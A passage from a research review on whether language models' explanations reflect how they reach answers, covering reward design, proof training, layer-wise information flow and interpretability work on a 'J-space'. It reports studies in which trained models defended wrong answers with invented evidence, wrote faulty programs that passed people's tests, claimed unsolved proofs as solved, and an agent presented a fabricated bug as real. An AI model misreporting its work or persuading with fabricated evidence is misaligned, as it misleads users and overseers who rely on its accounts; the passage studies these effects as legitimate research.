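With invented values of *p* = 0.4, *α* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.3, the mean reward is 0.54 and *σ* is about 0.50. Responses with sound reasoning have an average advantage of +0.72, and those with flawed reasoning average −0.48. But every response that reaches the right answer has an advantage of +0.92, so training reinforces it equally strongly whether its reasoning is sound or flawed. A third of the right answers come from flawed reasoning.

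The derivation relies only on soundness being correlated with right answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues use the same argument, with "long" in place of "correct", to explain why responses grow longer during training. They also accept that training could reinforce a bias that happens to produce right answers. Answer-only training therefore improves explanations to the extent that better explanations help the model get answers right.

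In experiments consistent with this account, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics answers and had a judge model grade the reasoning. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

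They also compared the same base model with a version that another group had trained on answers. Given enough attempts, the base model answered as many problems correctly as the trained one. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead on problems from two years of the AIME, an American competition with whole-number answers, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The model that judged the reasoning had only 8 billion parameters, which is a weakness, but it checked every chain of thought several times, and the researchers reviewed some of its verdicts by hand.

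### Experiments that change the reward

If different rewards shape answers and explanations, changing the reward should improve one without the other. Wen, Zhong and colleagues came close to showing this. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In their programming task, it wrote a program. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten for each program. The researchers compared the models before and after preference training:

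| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with better-chosen evidence or more believable invented evidence, and they contradicted themselves less. The programming result is weaker evidence about explanations, because the model wrote only a program. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, and it learned to write faulty programs that also passed the tests people devised.

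The researchers then rewarded the model only for correct outputs. On the reading task, it chose the right answer more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and led people to mark themselves as unsure. The earlier reward had made the arguments more persuasive without making the answers much better. Together, these results are the most direct evidence that training shapes answers and explanations differently, although the reading model was Llama 2 7B, which is now very old. The study also measured how convincing the arguments were, not their quality, and a true but clumsy argument could fail to persuade someone with three minutes to check it.

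Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied written solutions to school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct final answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training much of the text was unintelligible even when the answer was right. As training continued, people given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. Only a small penalty for moving away from the original model favoured readable text, and it was too weak to keep the solutions readable.

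To restore readability, the researchers trained a much smaller model to predict whether a solution was correct. In a "helpful" role, the large model earned reward for correct solutions that the small one found convincing. In a "sneaky" role, it earned reward for convincing wrong solutions, which the researchers then used to train the small model. After several rounds, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those from before training. Accuracy was substantially higher than at the start but lower than with answer-only training, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

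They suggest that developers could avoid this drawback by letting one model reason in any form and training a second to turn that reasoning into a readable justification. The answer and its explanation would then have separate origins by design. A reader of even an excellent justification would learn only how the second model had interpreted the first model's reasoning.

A third experiment tested whether the reasoning was needed. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its final answers. They measured causal importance by cutting the chain of thought short at every token and recording how much the probability of the final answer changed. They measured sufficiency by removing the answer from the chain and asking another model to work out the answer from what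 remained, once with the question and once without it. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On one task that involved transforming a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Apparently the model had learned to solve these tasks within its forward passes, and the reward didn't encourage it to write the solution out. Both measures reliably improved where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on whether the task requires written steps.

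The problem was also fairly easy to fix. Before reinforcement learning on eight of the worst tasks, the researchers trained the model on 64 worked explanations by a stronger model, with no separate final answers to imitate. After reinforcement learning, sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the explanations, and accuracy was higher too. Adding either measure to the reward generally improved both measures without reducing accuracy. At least in small models, then, the gap comes from what developers chose to reward, and models can solve the task without it.

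### Olympiad answers and olympiad proofs

Mathematics competitions offer a larger natural experiment, because some require only a final number and others require a proof. By early 2025, the best models rivalled top human competitors in competitions that required only a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven reasoning models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and former olympiad contestants marked each set of six solutions out of 42 points. The best model averaged 12.6 points. Seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks.

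The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem. Logical errors were the most common, and the models often dismissed a crucial step as trivial. They also tended to check a few small cases and assert that the pattern held in general, as in the second solution to the odd-number problem. This works reasonably well when only the final answer counts. Many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem didn't call for one. On one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, then abandoned this result and boxed the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute the boxing habit to training on final answers. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' behaviour and did not vary the training.

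The low scores are weaker evidence for the training claim than they appear, because the olympiad problems were also harder than those on which the models had excelled. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) makes a fairer comparison, using human graders to check the proofs that accompanied models' correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini were about equally good at final answers but differed considerably in how often their proofs were valid. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports that requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only about 8%. Difficulty therefore probably explains much of the olympiad failure, and a model could be nearly as good at proofs as at answers. The companies that made these models do not publish enough about their training to show whether different rewards caused the differences in proof validity.

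### Once proofs earned a reward

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model on graded proofs instead of final answers. They first needed a grader. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier model learned to list the faults in a proof and then predict the score. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

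Like the reward for final answers, this formula depends only on the answer, which here is the verifier's score, and not on the explanation, which is its list of faults. A verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0, invent the faults it lists and still receive full reward.

The researchers therefore trained another grader to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. Rewarding the explanation thus improved it without changing the accuracy of the answers, as the argument from training implies. But the same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement. The fault lists had also already reached 0.85 when only the score was rewarded, so most of their quality did not require a separate reward.

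For the model that writes proofs, Shao and colleagues also rewarded self-criticism. After each proof, the model had to assess it, and the total reward, again leaving out the format check, was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment)

A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0 if the model presents it as perfect, but can score 0.24 if the model gives an honest, well-founded list of its faults. Before this change, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors, much as the models in the olympiad test had.

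Mathematicians who marked DeepSeekMath-V2's best attempts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. For each problem, the model began with 64 candidate proofs, had each one checked 64 times, and revised the most promising for up to 16 rounds. Because the results relied on such a large search, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward. Other models had also improved. The original DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.0 on the American olympiad, and its May 2025 update, released half a year before DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 12.6, although the problems were already public when the update appeared.

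By late 2026, the weak proofs of early 2025 no longer reflected what the best models could do. Quanta Magazine reported that reasoning models had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. But Ren and colleagues showed, using olympiad-level problems, that models don't always derive a result when asked only for the answer.

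Proof training also depends on the grader. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic grader whose average marks for 14 models correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. Averages can agree even when many individual marks are wrong, and the researchers still recommend that people check individual results. If a grader can be fooled, as Sun and colleagues' damaged solutions fooled leading models, training on its marks also rewards proofs that fool it. Preference training has the same problem with human raters.

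### Different rewards, one network

Different rewards can still shape shared components, and a network with limited capacity may work better if it uses one component for two tasks. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku learned English, French and Chinese largely from different texts, yet it developed shared components for them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in each language, 20 of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual were active in all three. Anthropic reports that the model shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

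Whether answers and explanations come to share components may depend on what the explanation requires. A model can write "carried the 1" about thousands of sums without using whatever computed the total. That phrase is easy to learn by itself, so connecting it to the adding circuit would help little. A stock phrase isn't enough for a new proof, because each step has to be right for that particular problem. Sharing is therefore probably more common where an explanation is hard to fake. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes proofs and finds their faults with a single set of weights, but that alone doesn't show that it uses the same components for both.

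A better proof is also not necessarily a better account of how the model found it. Mathematicians rarely publish their wrong turns, and leaving them out doesn't make a proof worse. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from an account of how the model reasoned. Their reward and the proof scores of Shao and colleagues depend only on the text and whether it is correct. The causal-importance reward of Yu and colleagues comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, but it does not check that the model used the reasoning in the way the text describes.

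In a proof problem, the proof is the answer. An explanation of how the model found it would be a separate text, which none of these rewards covers. If a user asks for that explanation, the model can draw on mathematicians' many written accounts of their own discoveries, just as Claude could draw on descriptions of the school method.

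## What limits the flow of information inside a model

Training does little to reward a model for connecting its explanations to the computation behind its answers. Even if training rewarded this strongly, the model could connect them only where information can travel through the network.

In a transformer, information travels up through the layers and forward through the text, and in no other direction. At each layer, the attention step reads vectors that the layer below produced at the current and earlier positions. If *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the residual stream after layer *ℓ* at position *t*, then

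*h*(*ℓ*, *t*) depends directly only on *h*(*ℓ* − 1, *s*), for positions *s* ≤ *t*

A result that first appears at layer 30 is available at later positions only to layers above 30. The one exception is the output token, which enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it.

### A decision above the reporting layers

Suppose a user asks a 40-layer model why it answered "B". The model settles its answers at layer 30, and its machinery for describing itself sits in layers 15 to 25. These numbers are invented, but researchers can look for the real ones in models fine-tuned to make choices and describe those choices.

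As the model writes its reply, the layers that produce the report (15 to 25) can use what layers 14 to 24 computed at the position where the model answered. This may include recalled facts, partial results and an early leaning towards one option, but not anything computed at layer 30. Layers 31 to 40 can use the result from layer 30, but they cannot pass it back to layers 15 to 25.

The printed "B" reaches the reporting layers, but a choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers. The upper layers could also use the result from layer 30 to influence the next word of the explanation, which would then enter the bottom layer on the next pass. Information could pass to the lower layers this way one word at a time, and a chain of thought relies on the same loop. The model could also work through the question again while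 explaining, but it would then be describing this second computation, not the one that produced "B".

The layer limit therefore predicts that explanations will leave out the last part of a decision. It doesn't predict that they will be unconnected to the answer, because whatever the decision drew on from the lower layers stays readable. It also doesn't determine which layers make the decision and which report it, since training could place the decision lower or the reporting higher.

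### The cost in two-step questions

Two-step factual questions show what happens when a model computes a result late. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to recall John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't name, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. To find out at which layer each name became available, the researchers copied the vector from a given layer into a second prompt that made the model describe what it represented.

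On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate name first became readable at the end of the song title, at layer 7.7 of 40 on average. The final answer became readable at the end of the prompt, at layer 16.9 on average.

The models also failed many questions even though they could answer each step separately. Biran and colleagues suspected that the first step sometimes finished too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact needed for the second. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position and let the pass continue, which gave the model more layers to complete the second step. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

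Those figures are upper limits because the researchers counted a failure as corrected if any combination of layers worked, and a 40-layer model offers 780 combinations. Their evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate name appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two, including LLaMA 2 13B, it appeared slightly earlier.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found a second cause. Shi fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on altered facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models repeated the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. But when a question required them to use a new fact, for instance to name the head of state of that person's country, they were right only about 30% of the time. Before fine-tuning, they answered 51% to 54% of the same questions correctly using the original facts.

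Part of this fits the layer limit. When Shi inserted the model's own representation of the right entity into the unmodified models, it helped in the early and middle layers and failed in the late ones. But fine-tuning had also stored the fact in the wrong form. In Qwen2.5 7B, at the layer where the second step finishes reading its input, the vector for "the country she is a citizen of" was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Shi added a term to the training loss that penalises this:

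*L*(read) = ‖*h*(description) − *h*(entity)‖² / ‖*h*(entity)‖²

Here *h*(description) is the vector at the end of a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and *h*(entity) is the vector the original model produces when given "This is about Japan". A further term kept similar facts about other people unchanged. With the same number of layers, the success rate rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than the original models had achieved with their own knowledge.

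Before that repair, a model could correctly write that Lena Hart is Japanese and then wrongly name the head of state of her old country. This happened because ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model to state the fact without making it usable elsewhere in the network.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) also points to training. In its simple two-step task, a transformer failed completely on new combinations because training had not taught it that an entity in its output was the same as that entity in its input. Adding training examples that map each intermediate entity to itself fixed this. Models may learn this two-step skill slowly in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that it began to emerge only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and that 500 tokens of background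 text mostly removed it.

Models also do not always resolve the steps of longer chains in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, studied questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-step questions became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal in two-step questions, and in the older GPT-J the first intermediate entity still became readable before the final answer on four-step questions. Information still moved only from lower layers to higher ones. Llama 3 had apparently recalled a likely answer directly from the words of the question, before resolving the intermediate steps. If it then explained the answer step by step, the explanation could be a good argument and still not describe how the model reached the answer.

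### Judging an answer by reading it

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found a similar division in the signals that indicate whether a model's answer is true. They trained probes to detect false answers from a model's activations, then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". This changed the probe's prediction for some answers, which they call question-anchored, but not for others, which they call answer-anchored.

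The researchers sorted the cases by whether the verdict changed, so this test was bound to produce two groups. Two further tests are more informative. When the researchers replaced the key words with those of another question, the verdict changed much more often in the question-anchored group. When they removed the question and gave the model only its own finished answer, the verdicts in the answer-anchored group stayed largely the same. The pattern held for 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of factual questions.

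An answer-anchored verdict resembles an explanation that a model constructs from the printed answer. Both are based on the finished text and would be the same if someone else had written it. Neither needs access to the computation that selected the answer. In the invented 40-layer model, the reporting layers could take account of anything settled at layer 30 only through the printed answer.

Answer-anchored cases were more common for obscure subjects, where the models' answers were also less accurate. Explanations may likewise reveal least about a model's process when it is guessing. This is an extrapolation, because Luo and colleagues studied the outputs of probes, not text that the models wrote.

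### Is the separation architectural?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes the strongest claim about architecture, arguing that models have separate pathways for describing a procedure and for carrying it out. For example, when asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that 9.11 was larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly, used the same two numbers as an example, and concluded that 9.90 > 9.11. Zhang calls this mismatch "computational split-brain syndrome".

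The argument has three parts. First, "9.11" appears in training text as a date and a version number as well as a quantity, so its representation blends these uses and is hard to treat purely as a number. Second, feed-forward steps cannot compute exact operations such as multiplication, so they store patterns instead. Third, in next-token prediction, a description of a method and an example of its result are separate pieces of text to predict, with nothing to connect them.

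Only the part of Zhang's argument about feed-forward steps is strictly about architecture, and it proves less than Zhang needs. A network made of straight-line pieces can't equal *x* × *y* everywhere, but a good approximation over a limited range is enough, because the model only has to give the correct token the highest score. The dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark found are also approximate, and models still add correctly with them. Zhang attributes the separation itself to the training objective, which developers can change without changing the architecture. Yu and colleagues did so when they improved a small model's reasoning with 64 worked explanations.

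The decimal example is also evidence against a fixed limit, since the model, with the same weights, compared the same numbers correctly under a different prompt. Zhang accepts that written steps extend what a transformer can compute, and could reply that the worked example gave the model extra passes. That reply would preserve a claim about single passes, but it would also mean that a written description can guide execution after all, as it did in the algebra problems of Kudo and colleagues.

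Zhang's direct evidence for separate pathways comes from 250 arithmetic problems. Each was written as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts"), as a bare equation, and as a sentence about a situation such as a worker making parts. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, the vectors for the instructions lay well apart from those for the other two forms. But instructions are also worded differently from equations, and a model that encodes style would separate them for that reason alone. Zhang did not disable one supposed pathway to see whether the other still worked.

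### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues studied which internal representations a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscience theory that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel outside awareness, and a small shared channel makes selected information available to all of them.

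Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what a vector inside the model disposes it to write. A small change to the residual stream at layer *ℓ* alters the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in the later vector changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand passages of text:

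*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

A vector can be read by multiplying it by *J*(*ℓ*) and converting the result into word scores, as the model does after its last layer. The highest-scoring words are those that the vector makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many contexts removes effects that a vector has in only one of them.

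The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that a small number of these directions can form. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. Many of the 25 are related. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two at any single layer. The lens's readout is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. It contains task-related concepts from about 38% to 92% of the way up, then switches to the next token in the last layers.

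### Swapping the contents

The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the Soccer direction with the Rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

This result partly follows from the method, because the lens finds directions by their effect on words. So Gurnee and colleagues also derived a vector for each concept without the lens, from the model's activations when it is asked about that concept. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped each part at equal strength. They did the same for the unstated step in 90 two-step questions. A swap succeeded in the thinking task if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, and in the two-step questions if the matching answer was the most likely output.

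| What the researchers swapped | Naming the item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors and 10–15% for the unstated steps, yet it produced most of the effect in both tasks. The reasoning results are more surprising, since nothing in the lens's construction requires unstated steps to pass through it. In one example, the prompt asked for the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The lens showed "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In a separate set of 50 such questions, such swaps worked 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

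Swapping the intermediate concept (the animal, "spider") took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer ("8"). If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. It concludes that these computations read one shared representation. The example supports this conclusion, but across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that the directions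 for single words don't capture.

Another experiment tested whether information from earlier text reaches a later report. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and inserted a concept such as "lightning" while it was reading the user's message. The model named the concept in its reply 54% of the time. This fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of attention heads that relay J-space content most strongly, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. These heads are mostly in the first half of the layers where the J-space is active. In a 40-layer model, that would be roughly layers 15 to 26, close to the reporting layers in the invented example. If these heads are the main route, content that forms in later layers cannot easily reach a later explanation.

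Training on explanations can also change behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted it in the middle of a task. They then tested it without interruptions on cases in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model left its score at 0.25. Learning what to say when interrupted evidently affected how the model behaved without interruptions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reporting is a wholly separate system.

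### Processing outside the J-space

Other computations continued unchanged when the researchers altered the J-space. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had appeared in the lens at similar rates in every task, so its presence there did not guarantee that the model was using it.

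Line length is a clearer example. Models track how many characters a line contains so that they can break lines in the right place. While Claude continued a passage, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared. Claude answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The results were consistent across eleven passages.

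The line-length result matters for Zhang's claim because it shows that information outside the reportable set can enter that set when needed to answer a question, which a fixed architectural barrier would prevent. But the result doesn't show that the reported number comes from the same count that places the line breaks, since the model might count again when asked. Gurnee and colleagues have not established how content enters the J-space.

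To find out which abilities need the J-space, researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already about to write. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

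The line between automatic and flexible processing is less clear than these examples suggest. Anthropic's summary lists the recall of simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Yet on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model's score also fell well below Haiku 4.5's. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but they acknowledge that they can't tell in advance which tasks those will be.

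In one experiment on explanations, researchers found out which of two options the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then inserted the other option as the start of its reply. The model argued for the inserted option in 88% of cases. Immediately after the inserted choice, the lens showed the word "BUT" much more strongly than when they inserted the preferred option. When they inserted a factual error, the model almost always corrected itself or stopped. On matters of preference, the model's explanation usually followed the inserted answer, even though the representations it could have reported included a sign of the conflict.

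### The reply from neuroscience

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, discussed the study with Anthropic before publication and prompted some of its experiments. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark and regard the J-space as a close functional counterpart of the brain's workspace. The J-space is limited and selective, and many other processes can use its contents.

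Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between the brain's workspace and the model's. In the brain, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which they call ignition. The first draft of the study by Gurnee and colleagues had not shown this in the model. They then blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers the activations followed the mixture smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the layers they settled on one country or the other. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops between regions. A transformer passes through its layers once, and its only comparable loop is through the text it writes. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the succession of layers may partly make up for this. But a model that has run out of layers has to write something before it can do more processing, while a person can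 go back over a thought without speaking.

The same concept can also play different roles at different depths. Following a suggestion in the commentary, the researchers gave the model a passage that implied a country, such as France, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the concept from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but made it give that country about five times as often when asked for a different one. Removing the concept from the late layers made the model less likely to write the country's name in either task. So to share an origin, an answer and its explanation would have to use the same concept at compatible depths.

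Dehaene and Naccache link the J-space to Claude's account of how it added. They suspect that the J-space has limits similar to those of human introspection, but say there isn't yet enough evidence. They also write that a model's report has "little to do with" how it got the sum. This is too strong, because Claude's account was broadly correct about the last digits.

### What an explanation could draw on

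The workspace study supports both sides of the dispute. Models use the same store of concepts to reach answers and to report on them, as the shared-cause view requires. But much of the computation happens outside that store, so an explanation of it would have to come from somewhere else.

A single answer can involve processing both inside and outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and used the lens to track the intermediate results. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. If the model explained that it had added 4 and 17 to get 21 and then doubled it, the explanation would match steps that the researchers could observe and confirm by intervention. But the addition of 4 and 17 may well happen outside the J-space if the model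 does it in a way that resembles the two routes Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Even the reportable steps may appear too late for most attention heads to relay them to a later explanation. The values 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in layers after most of the heads that relay J-space content, although weaker traces of both appeared in earlier layers. When the model later explains its answer, it might use those traces or redo the sum. A test like the one suggested for 36 + 59, but replacing the value 21, could distinguish these possibilities.

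## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Nisbett and Wilson compared readers' accounts of what had affected them in a novel with outsiders' guesses, and researchers can make the same comparison with language models. If a model's explanation is just plausible text about the question, another capable model that knows the question and the answer should explain that answer equally well. If the explanation draws on the process that selected the answer, the first model should explain it better than the other model can. Such an advantage would be evidence of privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

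Later studies build on a test from *Looking Inward* (2024). The researchers trained models to predict facts about their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of what they would write. They also trained a second model to predict the first from records of the first model's behaviour. *Looking Inward* reports that in experiments with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, models still predicted themselves better than the second model did. But they had no advantage in predicting when they would give in to a user's hints or objections. When the response was long, they often did no better than guessing the most common behaviour.

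The researchers suggest that a model may simulate itself, working out internally what it would write and then extracting the requested fact. This would explain why models have trouble predicting long responses, which they probably can't simulate in one forward pass. Such a model would use the same machinery to predict its answer as to produce it, but it could correctly predict that it will answer B and still have no information about why.

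### Predicting answers from explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations by how much they help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, a measure called simulatability. If a model writes that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. If the model repeats the diagnosis, the explanation has misled the observer.

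The researchers gave 18 models short descriptions of cases from seven datasets. The models had to decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon resign, and explain the decision. The researchers then took another real case that differed in at most two characteristics. Five predictor models guessed how the original model would answer it, once with the explanation and once without. Both times they knew the original model's answer to the first case. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

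gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right about 70 of 100 cases without the explanations and 79 with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, a gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

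Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the vehicle continue straight, killing four men, when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it avoided intervening when the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

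Inconsistent answers account for only some of the shortfall. Gemma 3 27B sometimes changed its answer to the same question, so even a predictor that always knew its most likely answer would have reached a gain of 91.0%. The actual gain was 34.9%.

### Swapping in another model's explanation

A useful explanation need not be grounded. Any sensible account of a heart diagnosis might help a predictor by pointing out which symptoms matter. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer to the same case. They used only the three best models in each family, and predictors from outside both families involved:

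| Family of the model explained | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other families' explanations | Advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1–3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9–2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5–5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6–2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8–3.6) |

In all five model families, models' explanations of themselves did better than explanations from other models, even stronger explainers. For models that reason before answering, some of this advantage might come from having access to their own reasoning text. The Gemma 3 models do not reason this way but still had a smaller advantage, which Mayne and colleagues regard as evidence of introspection.

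The effect is consistent but small. Explanations from other model families produced 88% to 95% of the gain that self-explanations did, so most of an explanation's predictive value did not depend on which model wrote it. If predictors start out wrong in 30% of cases, as in the worked example, an advantage of 1.7 points means about one more correct prediction in 200.

The outsiders also had a harder job than the test's logic requires. Each explained its own answer, which happened to match the other model's, and had seen none of that model's decisions. They might have done better if they had seen some of those decisions and been asked to explain that model.

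A model's explanations could predict its answers slightly better than explanations from other model families do, even if a wholly separate process produced them. Suppose a model learned from its training text that chest pain matters more than age. The components that select its answers and those that write its explanations might both have learned this, with no connection between them when the model answers. Its explanations would then predict its answers better than explanations from a model that had learned to stress age. Mayne and colleagues excluded other models in the same family from the comparison. Those models are the most likely to have learned the same things, so the result cannot distinguish privileged access from the effect of shared training.

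### Training models to describe their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models can learn to describe what happens inside them. They used existing interpretability methods to work out the correct descriptions, then trained explainer models on tens of thousands of these. The model being explained stayed fixed, so "itself" here means a copy that the researchers had trained to explain the original. There were three tasks:

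- Describe a feature. The explainer receives a direction from the model's residual stream and writes what kind of text activates it.
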